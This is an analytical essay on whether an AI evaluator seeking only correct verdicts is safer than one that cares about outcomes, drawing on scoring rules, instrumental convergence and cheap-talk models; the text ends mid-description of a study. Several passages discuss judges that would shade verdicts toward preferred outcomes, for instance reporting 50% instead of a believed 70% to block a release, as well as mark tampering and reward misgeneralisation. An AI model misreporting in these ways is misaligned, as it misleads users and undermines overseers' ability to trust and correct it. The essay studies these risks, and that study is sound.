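# Whether an AI evaluator that seeks only a correct verdict is safer than one that cares about outcomes

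## AI judges, goals and the question at issue

An AI evaluator, or AI judge, is an AI system that gives a verdict, usually on the work or conduct of another AI system. The verdict may be a grade, a preference between two answers, a written critique or a probability that some statement is true. According to *A Survey on Agent-as-a-Judge* (You, Cai and colleagues, 2026), developers adopted such judges because human marking is slow and costly, human markers often disagree, and older automatic measures work only where there is a fixed rule or a reference answer. Early judges assessed only the material they were given. Many newer ones also search the web, run programs and decide what to look at next. A system that chooses its own steps towards a goal raises the old AI safety question of what else it might do to reach that goal. One proposal is that an evaluator is safe if its only goal is a correct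 verdict, because it would then have no stake in the verdict's consequences and so no reason to lie or seek control.

### What judges are for

The simplest use of an AI judge is to mark work. *Scientific Coding with Large Language Models* (2026) is about AI systems that write code for finite element analysis, which simulates physical structures by dividing them into small pieces. Three models, GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Opus 5.5 and Grok 4.7, judged each attempt separately. They all received the task, a step-by-step record of what the coding system had done, the program it submitted, a reference program and the test results. Each judge attached labels from a shared codebook, gave a short reason for each label and flagged uncertainty. The judges had to distinguish tests the coding system had run from tests it had only planned.

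*A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2025) describes an AI reviewer that checks every proposed change to OpenAI's code and, by October 2025, was also handling more than 100,000 proposed changes a day from outside the company. When it leaves a comment, the programmer changes the code about 53% of the time. Its developers wanted it to comment only where the expected benefit of a true finding outweighs the time spent checking it and the expected damage from a false alarm, and they accepted that it would miss some real bugs as a result. An AI judge in everyday use can therefore differ from a pure truth-seeker, because its designers have built a view about consequences into what it reports.

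Other judges assess how models behave. The AI company Anthropic released a set of tests called Petri in October 2025. An auditor model simulates situations that might lead the model under test to deceive or to cooperate with harmful requests, and a judge model scores the transcripts. Anthropic has used these tests in its alignment assessment of every Claude model since Claude Sonnet 4.5.

Training is probably the most far-reaching use of AI judges. In reinforcement learning, a model makes many attempts at a task, each attempt is scored, and the training procedure makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. Where no mechanical check exists, a judge can supply the score, and its errors then end up in the trained model's behaviour. In *Judging the Judges*, Liu, Harrington and colleagues (2026) trained the same small model on medical and scientific questions with five different judges, each marking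 answers against a rubric. The results varied substantially with the choice of judge alone. Trębacz and colleagues treat judging for training as distinct from code review. They consider it acceptable for a checker used in training to raise too many alarms and to draw on extra information about the task, whereas programmers soon stop reading a reviewer that annoys them.

### Why judges began to search

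You and colleagues describe the older, fixed-context judge as a function of two inputs, the thing judged, $x$, and any supporting material that comes with it, $C$. The judge has nothing else to go on except what the model learned in training. That is often enough for an essay or a chat reply. But an AI agent's log may record a file as saved when the file is not there, and the only way to find out is to check the disk. The verdict may also depend on a fact that is in neither the materials nor the model's memory, such as whether a dosage matches current prescribing information. You and colleagues wrote in an earlier version of the survey that a judge that only reads is assessing how correct an answer looks.

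An agentic judge works in a loop. At step $t$ it has a state $s_t$, made up of the case and everything found so far. It takes an action $a_t$, such as opening a file or running a test, and gets an observation $o_t$, which it adds to the state for the next step. At some step $T$ it stops and gives a verdict based on $s_T$. You et al. count a judge as agentic even when someone has fixed the sequence of checks in advance. The safety question concerns only evaluators that choose their own steps.

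The loop can be long. *The Verification Horizon* (2026), by the Qwen Team, who develop the Qwen models, describes a judge that checks whether each coding task's tests match its written instructions. Across several set-ups, it took 14 to 92 turns per case. Another of the team's judges clicks through a generated web page in a live browser, partly because coding models in training could exploit length to win marks from a judge that only read the source.

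Searching has helped AI judges in some tests. Trębacz et al. gave GPT-5 access to the whole code repository and the ability to run code, and it caught more critical issues with fewer false alarms than earlier reviewers, which had mostly seen only the changed lines. You et al. compared five agentic judges on three shared benchmarks and found the gains uneven.

### A running example: is this program correct?

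One small task can illustrate most of the arguments about judges. An evaluator receives a programming contest problem and a program submitted as a solution, and it must judge whether the program is correct. The variable $Y$ is 1 if the program is correct and 0 if it is not, and $q$ is the probability of correctness that the evaluator reports.

Deng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Verdict*, trained a judge for almost the same task, except that it accepts or rejects the program instead of giving a probability. The judge can write and run its own tests in a sandbox, an isolated computing environment, but has no access to the contest's official tests or a reference solution. It then submits a verdict and, if it identifies a possible fault, a description of the fault and a short program that prints an input on which the candidate should fail.

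It is easier to prove that a program is wrong than that it is right. One legal input that breaks the program proves that $Y = 0$, but passed tests do not prove that $Y = 1$ unless they cover every case. Suppose a program finds the shortest route on every map except those where two towns lie at distance zero. A judge could try a thousand random maps and see a thousand right answers. Its $q$ should then go up, but not to 1. A mathematical proof of correctness would settle the matter if the judge could find one, but *The Verification Horizon* cites Rice's theorem of 1953, by which no general procedure can decide any non-trivial property of what programs do. Contest problems cap the size of the input, so in principle a judge could try every case, but a list of a hundred thousand numbers allows far too many cases for any computer. In practice there is nearly always another test that might reveal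 an error.

Refuting a program is often easier than vouching for it, and this asymmetry partly explains why people who build judges disagree about how hard checking is. Trębacz and colleagues find that verifying can take less work than writing, since a few well-aimed checks may be enough to refute a proposed change. The Qwen Team hold that for today's coding agents verifying has become the harder job. But they also use "correct" in a broader sense, to mean that the program does what its user intended, and nobody ever writes that intention down in full. In the contest task, $Y$ is a definite fact whether or not anyone knows it, so the task mostly avoids this second difficulty and is a clean example.

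How much a sandbox helps depends on the judge. Deng and colleagues tested theirs on 900 programs, a third of them correct. On the harder problems, their starting model got 64.55% of verdicts right by reading alone and 65.34% with a sandbox, no better than rejecting every program (about 67%). On the easier problems, the sandbox raised the same model's accuracy from 66.42% to 85.56%. After training in this kind of work, the model reached 84.50% on the harder problems. The best of the much larger models in the comparison got 90.79% on those problems without running anything, so a stronger judge can work out by reading some of what a weaker one has to find by running code.

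### Agents, goals and oracles

In the sense that matters for safety, an agent is a system that chooses its actions because of their likely effects. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) proposes a question-answering system, Scientist AI, and classes it as not goal-directed because it "does not act to influence the environment towards a preferred state". The paper also allows that agency comes in degrees. A judge that picks its next test to expose a bug is at least partly an agent.

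An agent pursues a final goal for its own sake and an instrumental goal as a means to something else. The computer scientist Omohundro (2016), in *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence*, uses a chess-playing machine to show how a final goal produces instrumental ones. If the machine's goal is to play good chess, it has a reason to avoid being turned off, because it can't play when it is off. Nobody needs to program it to protect itself. For a truth-seeking judge of programs, the correct verdict would be the final goal. Running the program on a very large input would be an instrumental goal, and so would getting the computer time to do it.

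None of this implies that an AI has feelings. The philosopher Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, notes that we would not normally say people have a "drive" to fill out their tax returns, although people with very different aims all have reason to do it. A goal also differs from a reward, so rewarding correct verdicts does not guarantee a system that tries to find out what is correct. When Deng and colleagues, in a trial run, rewarded their judge for the verdict alone, it almost stopped testing programs, probably because 85% of the training programs were faulty and rejecting them without checking was usually right.

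Instrumental convergence is the thesis that agents with very different final goals will tend to pursue the same means. Bostrom's list of these means includes survival, keeping final goals unchanged, better reasoning and more information, better technology, and resources. The thesis is about what is likely across a wide range of goals and situations, so it allows exceptions. Bostrom pairs it with the orthogonality thesis, which holds that almost any level of intelligence could be combined with almost any final goal. If that is right, a very capable system that cares only about a correct verdict is at least possible, though Bostrom adds that a logically possible combination may still be hard to build.

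*Thinking inside the box* (Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom, 2012) defines an oracle as a proposed AI that does not act in the world except by answering questions. This definition restricts the system's actions but leaves its goal open, since a system with any goal could in principle be confined to answering questions. An agentic judge is less confined than a strict oracle because it acts before it answers, if only inside a sandbox. *Good and safe uses of AI Oracles* (2017) stresses that even a perfectly sealed oracle still affects the world through its answers.

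### The question and three answers to it

Suppose two equally capable evaluators judge the same submitted program. One has a purely epistemic goal, which is to reach a correct verdict and nothing else. The other has a world-directed goal, meaning that it cares how things turn out, including what follows from its verdict. It might want the program's users to come to no harm, or the company that wrote the program to do well. The question is whether the truth-only evaluator is safer, meaning less likely to deceive people, gather power or do damage while reaching its verdict. The answer is not obvious, because an evaluator that cares about the users has a reason of its own not to hurt them, which the truth-only evaluator lacks.

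One answer is that a truth-only goal removes the reason to deceive or to seize control. An evaluator that wants only to be right about a program has no motive to pass a faulty one, as it would if it wanted the company to prosper. *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams. Part I* (2019) makes a modest version of this case for question-answering systems whose only goal is to answer correctly. These have "some safety benefits", since they affect the world only through their answers and their designers can leave out long-term goals. A judge that searches fails the first condition, and whether it meets the second depends on whether "correct" covers only this verdict or every verdict it will ever give.

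The opposing view is that a goal's content matters much less than the power of the search pursuing it, so any goal brings back the same dangers once the search is capable enough. Bostrom imagines an agent whose final goal is to make 32 paperclips. Having made them, it can use spare resources to check that there really are 32, then check again, and keep acquiring resources for further checks as long as nothing else it could do has a higher expected value. The pattern carries over easily, perhaps too easily, to an agent that seeks a correct verdict, because a judge of programs can nearly always think of one more test. *Oracle AI*, an entry in the wiki of the Alignment Forum (a discussion site for AI safety research), gives a more abstract form of the argument. Few of the many things a system could believe are correct, so something has to select the correct ones, and that selection is itself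 an optimisation process with a goal.

The remaining answer is that safety comes from having no goal at all. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (2026) proposes a system trained to estimate how probable statements are, given a body of data, without being "an agent that selects outputs to achieve goals". The proposal is motivated partly by the worry about convergence, and the paper cites theoretical arguments that self-preservation and power-seeking are near-universal consequences of goal-directed optimisation. Such a predictor would read the contest problem and the submitted program and return a $q$, but it would not search for a counterexample to improve that number. Someone or something else would have to decide which tests to run, and the paper acknowledges that its guarantees do not prevent people from building the predictor into a larger system that is an agent.

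## What counts as a purely epistemic goal

The purely epistemic goal, a correct verdict and nothing else, has an exact form. Let $w$ stand for a complete history of the world, including what the evaluator does, what it reports and what happens afterwards. The evaluator's utility, a number for how much it prefers that history, then has the form

$$U(w) = S(q(w), Y(w)),$$

where $q(w)$ is the verdict, $Y(w)$ is the fact and $S$ scores the match between them. Two histories with the same $q$ and the same $Y$ get the same utility, even if the evaluator's tests crashed a hospital's computers in one of them. A world-directed goal is one whose utility can differ between two such histories, for instance because the program's users lose their data in one and keep it in the other.

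### Scores that make honesty pay

For yes-or-no facts a common choice is the Brier loss, $(Y-q)^2$, named after the meteorologist Glenn Brier. It is 0 for a perfect verdict and 1 for a completely confident mistake, and since a low loss is good, $S = -(Y-q)^2$. In the program-judging task, suppose the evidence so far leaves the evaluator with a belief $p$ that the program is correct. If it reports $q$, its expected loss is

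$$p(1-q)^2 + (1-p)q^2 = (q-p)^2 + p(1-p).$$

Reporting $q = p$ makes $(q-p)^2$ zero. An evaluator that is 70% sure expects a loss of 0.21 if it reports 70%, 0.30 if it reports 100%, and 0.25 if it reports 50%. The other part of the expected loss, $p(1-p)$, measures how unsure the evaluator is. The evaluator can't reduce this part by changing its report, but more evidence will reduce it on average.

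The Brier loss is one example of a proper scoring rule. Gneiting and Raftery (2005) give the general definition in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*. In this definition, $S(P,Q)$ is the score a forecaster who believes $Q$ expects from reporting $P$. The rule is proper if $S(Q,Q) \geq S(P,Q)$ for every $P$ and $Q$, and strictly proper if the two sides are equal only when $P = Q$. Gneiting and Raftery trace the idea to at least 1952, and atmospheric scientists developed much of the method to check weather forecasts. According to *Proper scoring rules for estimation* (2025), such rules also served as a foundation for the theory of subjective probability by the 1970s.

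Reasonable-looking alternatives can fail to make an honest report the single best choice. With the plain difference $|Y-q|$ as the loss, the evaluator that is 70% sure expects a loss of 0.42 from an honest report and 0.30 from claiming certainty, so it should exaggerate. Giving one point for each correct accept-or-reject verdict is proper but not strictly proper, because the verdict reveals only whether the evaluator's belief is above or below one half. Rescaling can also make a proper rule improper. Gneiting and Raftery warn that this generally happens with skill scores, which set a reference forecast at 0 and a perfect one at 1.

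All of this assumes that the report doesn't affect the fact it describes. *Safe Uses of AI Oracles* (Armstrong and O'Rourke, 2017) describes a family of proper scoring rules, one of which is $2Yq - q^2$. This equals the negative Brier loss, $-(Y-q)^2$, plus $Y^2$. Since the oracle can't influence $Y^2$, the same answer is optimal under both rules. An evaluator that could influence $Y$ would have different incentives under each. Under the Brier loss, a confident and correct "this program works" ($Y = 1$) scores the same as a confident and correct "this program fails" ($Y = 0$). Under $2Yq - q^2$, the first scores 1 and the second 0, which would give the evaluator a reason to prefer working programs. A purely epistemic goal therefore requires a proper rule that also gives a perfectly accurate report the same score whatever the fact is, so that $S(1,1) = S(0,0)$.

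### The shopping list and the detective's record

In section 32 of *Intention* (1957), the philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe imagined a man who shops from a list while a detective follows him and writes down what he buys. In *The Foundations of Epistemic Decision Theory*, Konek and Levinstein quote her account of how the two lists differ. Suppose both lists say butter, but the man has bought margarine. The detective's mistake is in his record, whereas the man's mistake is in what he bought, and it would be absurd for him to fix it by changing the word on his list.

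Philosophers call this a difference in direction of fit. A belief, like the record, should change to fit the world, whereas a desire, like the shopping list, calls for a change in the world. *Against representations with two directions of fit* notes that the distinction extends to objects. A car's speed indicator should match the car's speed, and drivers should adjust their speed to a speed-limit sign. The same paper points out that Anscombe did not use the phrase "direction of fit", and Kissine (2007), in *Direction of Fit*, gives John Searle most of the credit for making the notion common.

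A match score can be improved by changing either the report or the world. Suppose a judge with loss $(Y-q)^2$ has reported $q = 1$ for a faulty program, so $Y = 0$ and the loss is 1. The judge can remove the loss by changing the report to 0 or by repairing the program. The formula does not distinguish correcting the report from tampering with the program.

*Against representations with two directions of fit* argues that nothing can have both directions of fit at once. Suppose a detective's record says "bananas" when the basket holds none. If the record and the basket are both supposed to change, the detective deletes the word just as someone puts bananas in the basket, and the two disagree again. A match score avoids this problem because either change is enough, and an evaluator that maximises the score will make whichever change is easier.

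Konek and Levinstein assess a state of belief by how well it fits the world, but they assess an act, including the act of adopting a belief, by what it causes. A belief that made itself true would be accurate, but on their view its power to change the world adds nothing to its value as a belief. An evaluator that chooses its steps to maximise $S$ is performing acts, so something else has to make it fit its verdict to $Y$ rather than $Y$ to its verdict. Its designers might leave it no means of changing $Y$, or score it against $Y$ as it stood before the evaluator began. The essay *Partial Agency* treats this "directionality" as another name for what AI researchers have also called stop-gradients. A stop-gradient makes a training procedure treat some quantity as a constant, so that the system adjusts the verdict as though the fact could not change.

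Kissine objects that direction of fit remains a metaphor. Someone who believes it will rain tomorrow also expects the world to match the belief, much as someone who wants rain does. The objection has some force for evaluators that make forecasts. The comparison to a detective's record works best for facts that already hold when the inquiry starts, and an evaluator predicting whether a program will crash in its first month of use has no such fact to record yet.

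### Four systems and five tests

It is easy to run together four quite different systems under the name of a truth-seeking AI.

A disinterested predictor's data and prior beliefs determine the probability it returns. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* calls such an answer honest if no preference about its effects influenced it. An honest answer in this sense can still be wrong, because the predictor may have too little data or computing time. A verdict seeker chooses what to examine in order to get one particular verdict right, and its utility is $S(q,Y)$ for a single $Y$.

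A long-run accuracy maximiser adds up scores over a series of questions, so its utility is $\sum_t \gamma^t S(q_t, Y_t)$, where $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, sets how much later questions count. At $\gamma = 0$ only the present question counts and the system is a verdict seeker. An evaluator with a world-directed goal puts something besides the match into its utility. It may judge just as accurately, but accuracy is then at least partly a means. (A knowledge-seeking agent, which theorists define as one that values learning without limit, is something else again, since it has no particular question to settle.)

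Five tests tell the four apart.

| | Does it choose its evidence? | Can it affect $Y$? | Over how many questions does it care? | Does it count the costs of its inquiry? | What settles "correct"? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disinterested predictor | No | Perhaps, but this plays no part in its answer | None, as it pursues nothing | It makes no inquiry | The fact, though it does not act to match it |
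| Verdict seeker | Yes | Depends on its tools and on $Y$ | One | No | The fact, if training instilled the intended goal |
| Long-run accuracy maximiser | Yes | As above, with more time and more occasions | Many | Only where they reduce later accuracy | The fact, with the same proviso |
| World-directed evaluator | If it helps | Depends on its tools and on $Y$ | Any number | Those that touch what it cares about | The fact, but it may prefer an incorrect verdict |

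In *The Scientist AI*, Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues propose a predictor that, when two theories fit all past observations equally well, averages over them and has no drive to find an experiment that would separate them. An evaluator that seeks a correct verdict would run that experiment. A predictor can still use evidence that others have gathered. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* allows searches and program runs around its predictor as long as the results enter only as information for the current query and the calls do not train the predictor to steer the world.

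The power to affect $Y$ is a feature of the evaluator's situation, not of its goal. The same judge may have no influence over whether last year's release contained a bug but a great deal over whether next month's release will contain one.

A puzzle by the philosopher Hilary Greaves, which Konek and Levinstein discuss, shows how much the number of questions matters. Emily sees a child playing in front of her. Ten more children in a summerhouse can read her mind, and each will come out to play with probability $1 - 0.5x$, where $x$ is her confidence that the child in front of her is there. If she sets $x = 1$, each of the ten comes out with probability 0.5. Her best forecast for each is then 0.5, which gives an expected Brier loss of 0.25 per child, or 2.5 in total. If she sets $x = 0$, she takes the full loss of 1 on the child she can see, but all ten are certain to come out and she can predict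 them perfectly, so her total loss is only 1. A verdict seeker with a question only about the visible child would report 1, but an evaluator that adds up its accuracy over all eleven questions has a reason to report 0.

Greaves concluded that theories which derive the rules of rational belief from the pursuit of accuracy imply that Emily should take this bribe. Konek and Levinstein reply that taking it is the best act if accuracy is all she wants, but that the resulting belief is irrational, because fit is the standard for beliefs. Their reply may well save the theory of rational belief, but it does little to reassure anyone building a long-run accuracy maximiser, because such a system chooses acts and would still have reason to take the bribe.

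A designer might penalize inquiry by giving the evaluator the utility $S(q,Y) - \lambda c$, where $c$ is the computing time used or the damage done and $\lambda$ is the weight on $c$. This is often sensible, but the goal is then no longer purely epistemic, because two histories with the same verdict and the same fact can differ in utility. A time limit that someone else enforces leaves the goal unchanged and restricts only what the evaluator can do to pursue it.

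No training procedure has direct access to $Y$, so what counts as "correct" is settled by a mark, $M$, that some person or program produces, and the evaluator's score is $S(q, M)$. In the design of Armstrong and O'Rourke, an automated system records how the matter turned out and scores the oracle against that record, and the design is safe only if nobody can manipulate the system. If $M$ and $Y$ agreed throughout training, we cannot tell from the evaluator's correct verdicts which of them it learned to match. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* describes a simple case of the same ambiguity. Researchers trained an agent to collect a coin that always lay at the end of a video game level. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and ran to the end of the level.

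### Affordances, goal-directedness and intelligence

LawZero, the research organisation developing Scientist AI, breaks agency down into three components, which Fornasiere and colleagues call pillars and treat as matters of degree. Affordances are the actions open to a system. A weighing scale can only display a weight, while a language model with internet access can send emails and run code. Goal-directedness is the capacity to hold preferences about the environment and to favour behaviour that serves them. Intelligence, which includes memory and reasoning, is the ability to acquire and use knowledge efficiently. A system is more agentic the more it has of all three, and the proposal starts from the premise that removing any one of them greatly reduces the risk. LawZero aims to keep the intelligence and limit the other two.

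One test for goal-directedness is whether a system prefers one outcome in its environment to another, all else being equal. A chess engine passes because it prefers winning to losing. Fornasiere and colleagues say that a classifier trained with log likelihood has no such preference, since its objective follows naturally from making observations. They say that a classifier that gives one class double weight does.

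Some arithmetic shows what the double weight does. Under log likelihood, the loss is $-\log q$ when the program is correct and $-\log(1-q)$ when it is faulty, and the expected loss is lowest at $q = p$. If the designer doubles the loss on correct programs, the best report becomes

$$q = \frac{2p}{1+p}.$$

The classifier now assigns a probability of 0.67 to "correct" for a program that has an even chance of being correct, and no evidence supports the higher number.

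The example works for classifiers, but it does not settle the matter for a judge that searches. Under log likelihood or the Brier loss, a verdict seeker has no preference between a correct program and a faulty one, so it passes the test if the outcomes in question are the facts under judgement. But it does prefer histories in which its verdict is right, and it acts to bring them about, much as the chess engine acts to win. An ordinary classifier does not act to make its answer match the facts. Training has already adjusted it, and it simply computes an answer. A verdict seeker is therefore neutral between answers but still has a goal, whereas a disinterested predictor is meant to be neutral and have no goal.

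### A thermometer, a pathologist, a detective and an examiner

When a thermometer is wrong, its owner fixes the thermometer rather than heating the room to match the reading. This use gives the thermometer a direction of fit, but it has no goal, so it is about the simplest possible disinterested predictor. A thermostat has the opposite direction of fit, because someone sets a temperature and the heater brings the room to it. A device could implement a match score with a movable needle, a heater, and a circuit that reduces the squared difference between the displayed and actual temperatures by whichever means takes less power. If moving the needle took more power than heating the room, the device would heat a cold room to make its reading true.

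A pathologist deciding whether a tissue sample contains cancer chooses which stains to apply and may ask for a second sample, as a verdict seeker would. Nothing the pathologist does can change what the tissue contained when the surgeon removed it. But a decent pathologist also weighs the pain of another biopsy and the harm of delaying treatment, and so does not have a purely epistemic goal. Without those concerns, the pathologist would have a reason to order any biopsy that might move $q$ even slightly. If the question is instead whether the patient will be alive in five years, the diagnosis can change the answer by changing the treatment.

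Anscombe's detective could make a false entry true by slipping butter into the shopper's basket. The record would then be accurate, but the detective would have failed at the job. A detective who investigates a burglary has no such option, because nobody can change who committed it. But if the police count a case as solved when a court convicts someone, the detective can improve the mark by planting evidence. When the fact can't be changed, the detective can't improve the mark through $Y$ but can still do so through $M$.

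The most troublesome case is an examiner who passes a paper as correct, then notices an error in it and quietly rewrites the answer. Whether this satisfies a match score depends on how $Y$ is defined. If $Y$ is about the paper now on the desk, then $q = 1$, $Y = 1$ and the loss is zero. If $Y$ is about the paper as the candidate handed it in, $Y$ stays at 0, and the examiner gains only if someone later marks the verdict against the altered copy. Similarly, a judge with permission to edit a folder can make "the program in this folder is correct" true, but it can't change whether a particular text solves the problem, because that is a mathematical fact. Defining $Y$ carefully therefore gives a match score some of the direction it otherwise lacks without reducing accuracy, although it doesn't protect the mark from tampering.

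### A category or a point on a scale

A goal either is or isn't purely epistemic, depending on whether the evaluator's utility varies with anything besides the match. "Epistemic agent" is a much less precise description of a system, because the freedom to choose evidence, the reach of the system's tools and the weight $\gamma$ on later questions all come in degrees. Two evaluators could share the same $S$ and behave quite differently if one has ten minutes in a sandbox and the other has network access and a thousand future cases to get right. A reader can infer from the label what both would be willing to trade for a better match, but very little about how far they would go to get one.

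A system can also move along the scale after its initial training. Fornasiere and colleagues hold that a language model trained to reproduce the distribution of human text is not goal-directed relative to that text, but further training on instructions, reinforcement learning or surrounding software can easily give it goals. Even an exact category may be hard to apply from outside. Correct verdicts on past programs, however many, could not prove that an evaluator's utility has exactly the form $S(q,Y)$, because a small weight on something else might not have changed any answers yet.

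## Why an evaluator with a stake in the outcome may misreport

The main argument for giving an evaluator a purely epistemic goal is that it removes a reason to lie. Suppose an evaluator cares how things turn out, somebody acts on its verdict, and it can predict, at least roughly, what they will do after each verdict it might give. If it then gives the verdict whose consequences it expects to like best, that verdict may be false. This argument doesn't apply to an evaluator that seeks only a correct verdict, because such an evaluator doesn't care how things turn out.

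An evaluator with a stake may also care about accuracy, or its designers may reward it for accuracy. Suppose its utility is the negative Brier loss plus $kq$, where $k$ measures how much it gains when it reports more confidence in the program. If it believes the program is correct with probability $p$, its expected utility is

$$-(q-p)^2 - p(1-p) + kq,$$

which is highest at $q = p + k/2$. With $k = 0.1$, an evaluator that is 70% sure reports 75%. More testing doesn't reduce this distortion, since $k/2$ is the same whatever the evidence says.

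An evaluator needs even less incentive to lie when users act on a threshold. Suppose users release a program if the evaluator reports $q \geq 0.9$, and the evaluator believes 0.8. Reporting 0.9 lowers its expected score by only $(0.1)^2 = 0.01$, which a very small interest in the release can outweigh.

### How much a biased judge can tell its users

Users who know $k$ can recover the evaluator's belief from most verdicts by subtracting $k/2$. This works because the accuracy score penalises each further point of exaggeration more heavily than the last. The correction fails when exaggeration carries no penalty, which is the case *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) analyses.

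In a standard version of their model, an expert (the sender) learns a number $\theta$, which is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. The sender sends a message to a receiver, who chooses an action $a$. The receiver wants $a$ to equal $\theta$ and loses $(a-\theta)^2$. The sender wants $a$ to equal $\theta + b$ and loses $(a-\theta-b)^2$, where $b$ is the sender's bias. Both know $b$, and the receiver can't check the message. For a judge of programs, $\theta$ might be the share of real inputs that a program handles correctly, and $a$ might be how heavily users rely on it. A judge with $b = 0.05$ wants users to rely on the program slightly more than they should.

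Exact reports can't last in this setting. If users believed whatever number they heard, a judge that found 0.60 would report 0.65. If they learned to subtract 0.05, it would report 0.70. In an equilibrium, neither side gains by changing its strategy alone. Crawford and Sobel proved that in every equilibrium, the sender (here, the judge) reveals only which of several intervals contains $\theta$, much as a letter grade gives only the range of a score.

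The widths of the grades follow from one condition. Let $t_0 = 0 < t_1 < \dots < t_N = 1$ be the boundaries of $N$ grades. A receiver who hears a grade chooses the middle of its interval. A sender whose $\theta$ lies exactly on a boundary $t_i$ must be indifferent between the grades on either side, so its preferred action has to lie halfway between the two midpoints:

$$t_i + b = \frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{t_{i-1}+t_i}{2} + \frac{t_i+t_{i+1}}{2}\right).$$

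Rearranging gives $t_{i+1} - t_i = (t_i - t_{i-1}) + 4b$, so each grade is wider than the one below it by $4b$. Over $N$ grades the extra widths add up to $4b(1 + 2 + \dots + (N-1)) = 2N(N-1)b$. This total must be less than 1 because the lowest grade must have positive width.

The judge can convey three grades only if $12b < 1$, and four only if $24b < 1$. With $b = 0.05$, these values are 0.6 and 1.2, so the judge can convey at most three grades. The boundaries between them fall at about 0.13 and 0.47, and the users respond with 0.07, 0.30 or 0.73. The top grade covers more than half the scale, so a judge biased in favour of programs can be fairly precise about bad ones but only vague about good ones. Two grades require $4b < 1$, so at a bias of 1/4 or more the users learn nothing from the judge's message.

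| Bias $b$ | Most grades the judge can convey | Users' typical error |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 1 | 0.29 |
| 0.10 | 2 | 0.18 |
| 0.05 | 3 | 0.13 |
| 0.01 | 7 | 0.06 |
| 0.001 | 22 | 0.02 |

The typical error is the root-mean-square gap between the users' action and $\theta$ when the judge conveys as many grades as it can.

The users know the judge's bias and allow for it, so the judge doesn't fool them on average. But they get less information, which is worse for the judge too, since its expected loss is theirs plus $b^2$. At $b = 0.05$ the users' expected loss is about 0.016, but if they let the judge choose $a$ itself, their loss would be only $b^2 = 0.0025$. Users of a slightly biased judge thus have a reason to hand over the decision, which is a problem for anyone who wants humans to keep control.

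Real users of an AI judge probably don't know its bias $b$. If they take its reports at face value, they get all the detail, but every decision they make shifts by $b$, and they may never notice.

### When a judge with a stake would still tell the truth

A judge that cares about outcomes has a reason to misreport only if it wants something different from what its users want. At $b = 0$ nothing limits the number of grades, and the judge can simply tell its users $\theta$. This favours giving judges good values over giving them none, and a later section discusses whether such values make a judge safer in other ways. But the match has to be very close. A bias of a thousandth of the scale already limits the judge to 22 grades, and nobody can yet verify an AI system's values that precisely. A verdict seeker doesn't need to match the users' values, because it has no preferred action.

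A judge that shares its users' values may still misreport if it expects them to misuse a truthful report. Suppose users release programs when $q \geq 0.7$, and a judge that cares about the users as much as they do themselves thinks this threshold is reckless. If it believes the probability is 70%, it might report 50%. It could instead report 70% and argue against release, but if it expects to lose the argument, reporting 50% is more likely to prevent the release. Even if the judge is right about the threshold, the users get a number that mixes evidence about the program with a view about what they should do, and they can't separate the two.

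Checking an evaluator's verdicts reduces misreporting, but rare or unreliable checks require larger incentives. Suppose somebody establishes the truth in a fraction $c$ of cases and penalises the evaluator by $\lambda$ times its Brier loss in those cases. An evaluator that believes the probability is $p$ and gains $k$ per unit of reported probability does best by reporting $p + k/(2c\lambda)$. Checking one verdict in ten instead of all of them therefore multiplies the exaggeration by ten unless the penalty also rises tenfold. *Expert Incentives under Partially Contractible States* (Xia, 2025) studies how to pay an expert when the only evidence about the truth is noisy. If that evidence carries some information about every possible state, the right contract can induce any feasible inquiry and an honest report, but the cost can grow without limit as the evidence gets noisier. For example, suppose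 a check is right 70% of the time and the evaluator earns $R$ when its verdict agrees with the check. An evaluator that knows the answer expects $0.7R$ for telling the truth and $0.3R$ for lying, so it does better by lying if its stake in the outcome is worth more than $0.4R$. If the check is right only 51% of the time, a stake above $0.02R$ is enough. Xia's expert cares only about pay and the cost of learning, so an evaluator that also cares about the outcome is a harder case.

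Asking more judges is not a reliable substitute for checking their verdicts. In *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026), majority voting among AI judges did not reliably improve accuracy, because their errors were not independent. Voting would help even less if the judges shared a stake, since they would all have reason to err in the same direction.

*Noisy talk* (Blume, Board and Kawamura, 2007) reviews several other changes that economists have found restore some honesty. Extra rounds of conversation can leave both sides better off. A sender that cares enough about seeming honest may reveal everything, but if it also cares what the receiver does, asking it for more detail can give it a new reason to lie. The paper also shows that a channel that sometimes replaces the message with a random one can improve communication for almost every level of bias.

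The more practical remedy for a judge of programs is to demand evidence that anyone can verify. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* contrasts models like Crawford and Sobel's with models of verifiable disclosure, in which people can withhold information but can't lie about it. A judge that must supply a failing input with every rejection can't invent a fault, though it can still keep quiet about one it has found. The requirement therefore stops a judge biased against a program but does much less about one biased in its favour.

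### Telling an outcome goal from a bias

An AI judge might call a faulty program correct because it is pursuing an outcome that the verdict would bring about, or because it is biased toward long comments and a confident tone. Experiments have to separate these causes, and one way is to keep the program fixed and reverse the stated consequence of the verdict. A judge pursuing an outcome should then shift its verdicts the other way, while one that is merely biased should err in the same direction as before.

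Evaluators are often biased even when they have no stake in the outcome. *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (2026) applied twelve tests of sensitivity to cues that should not matter. The median 2026 language-model judge changed 9.7 more verdicts per 100 than chance would produce, close to the 8.7 for the older GPT-4o. *The Silent Judge* (2025) labelled the same responses as new (2025) or old (1950). GPT-4o's verdicts on creative writing shifted by 16% towards whichever response carried the newer date, but its written justifications never mentioned the labels. Seeking only a correct verdict would not by itself remove errors like these.

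Gupta, Nair and colleagues (2026), in *Context Over Content*, tested whether telling judge models about the consequences of their verdicts changes those verdicts. Three judge models marked 1,520 responses, from harmless to plainly dangerous, as safe or unsafe under each of four system prompts, giving 18,240 verdicts. One prompt mentioned no consequences. The others added that low-scoring models would be retrained, that low-scoring models would be permanently withdrawn, or that high-scoring models would be released to millions of users.

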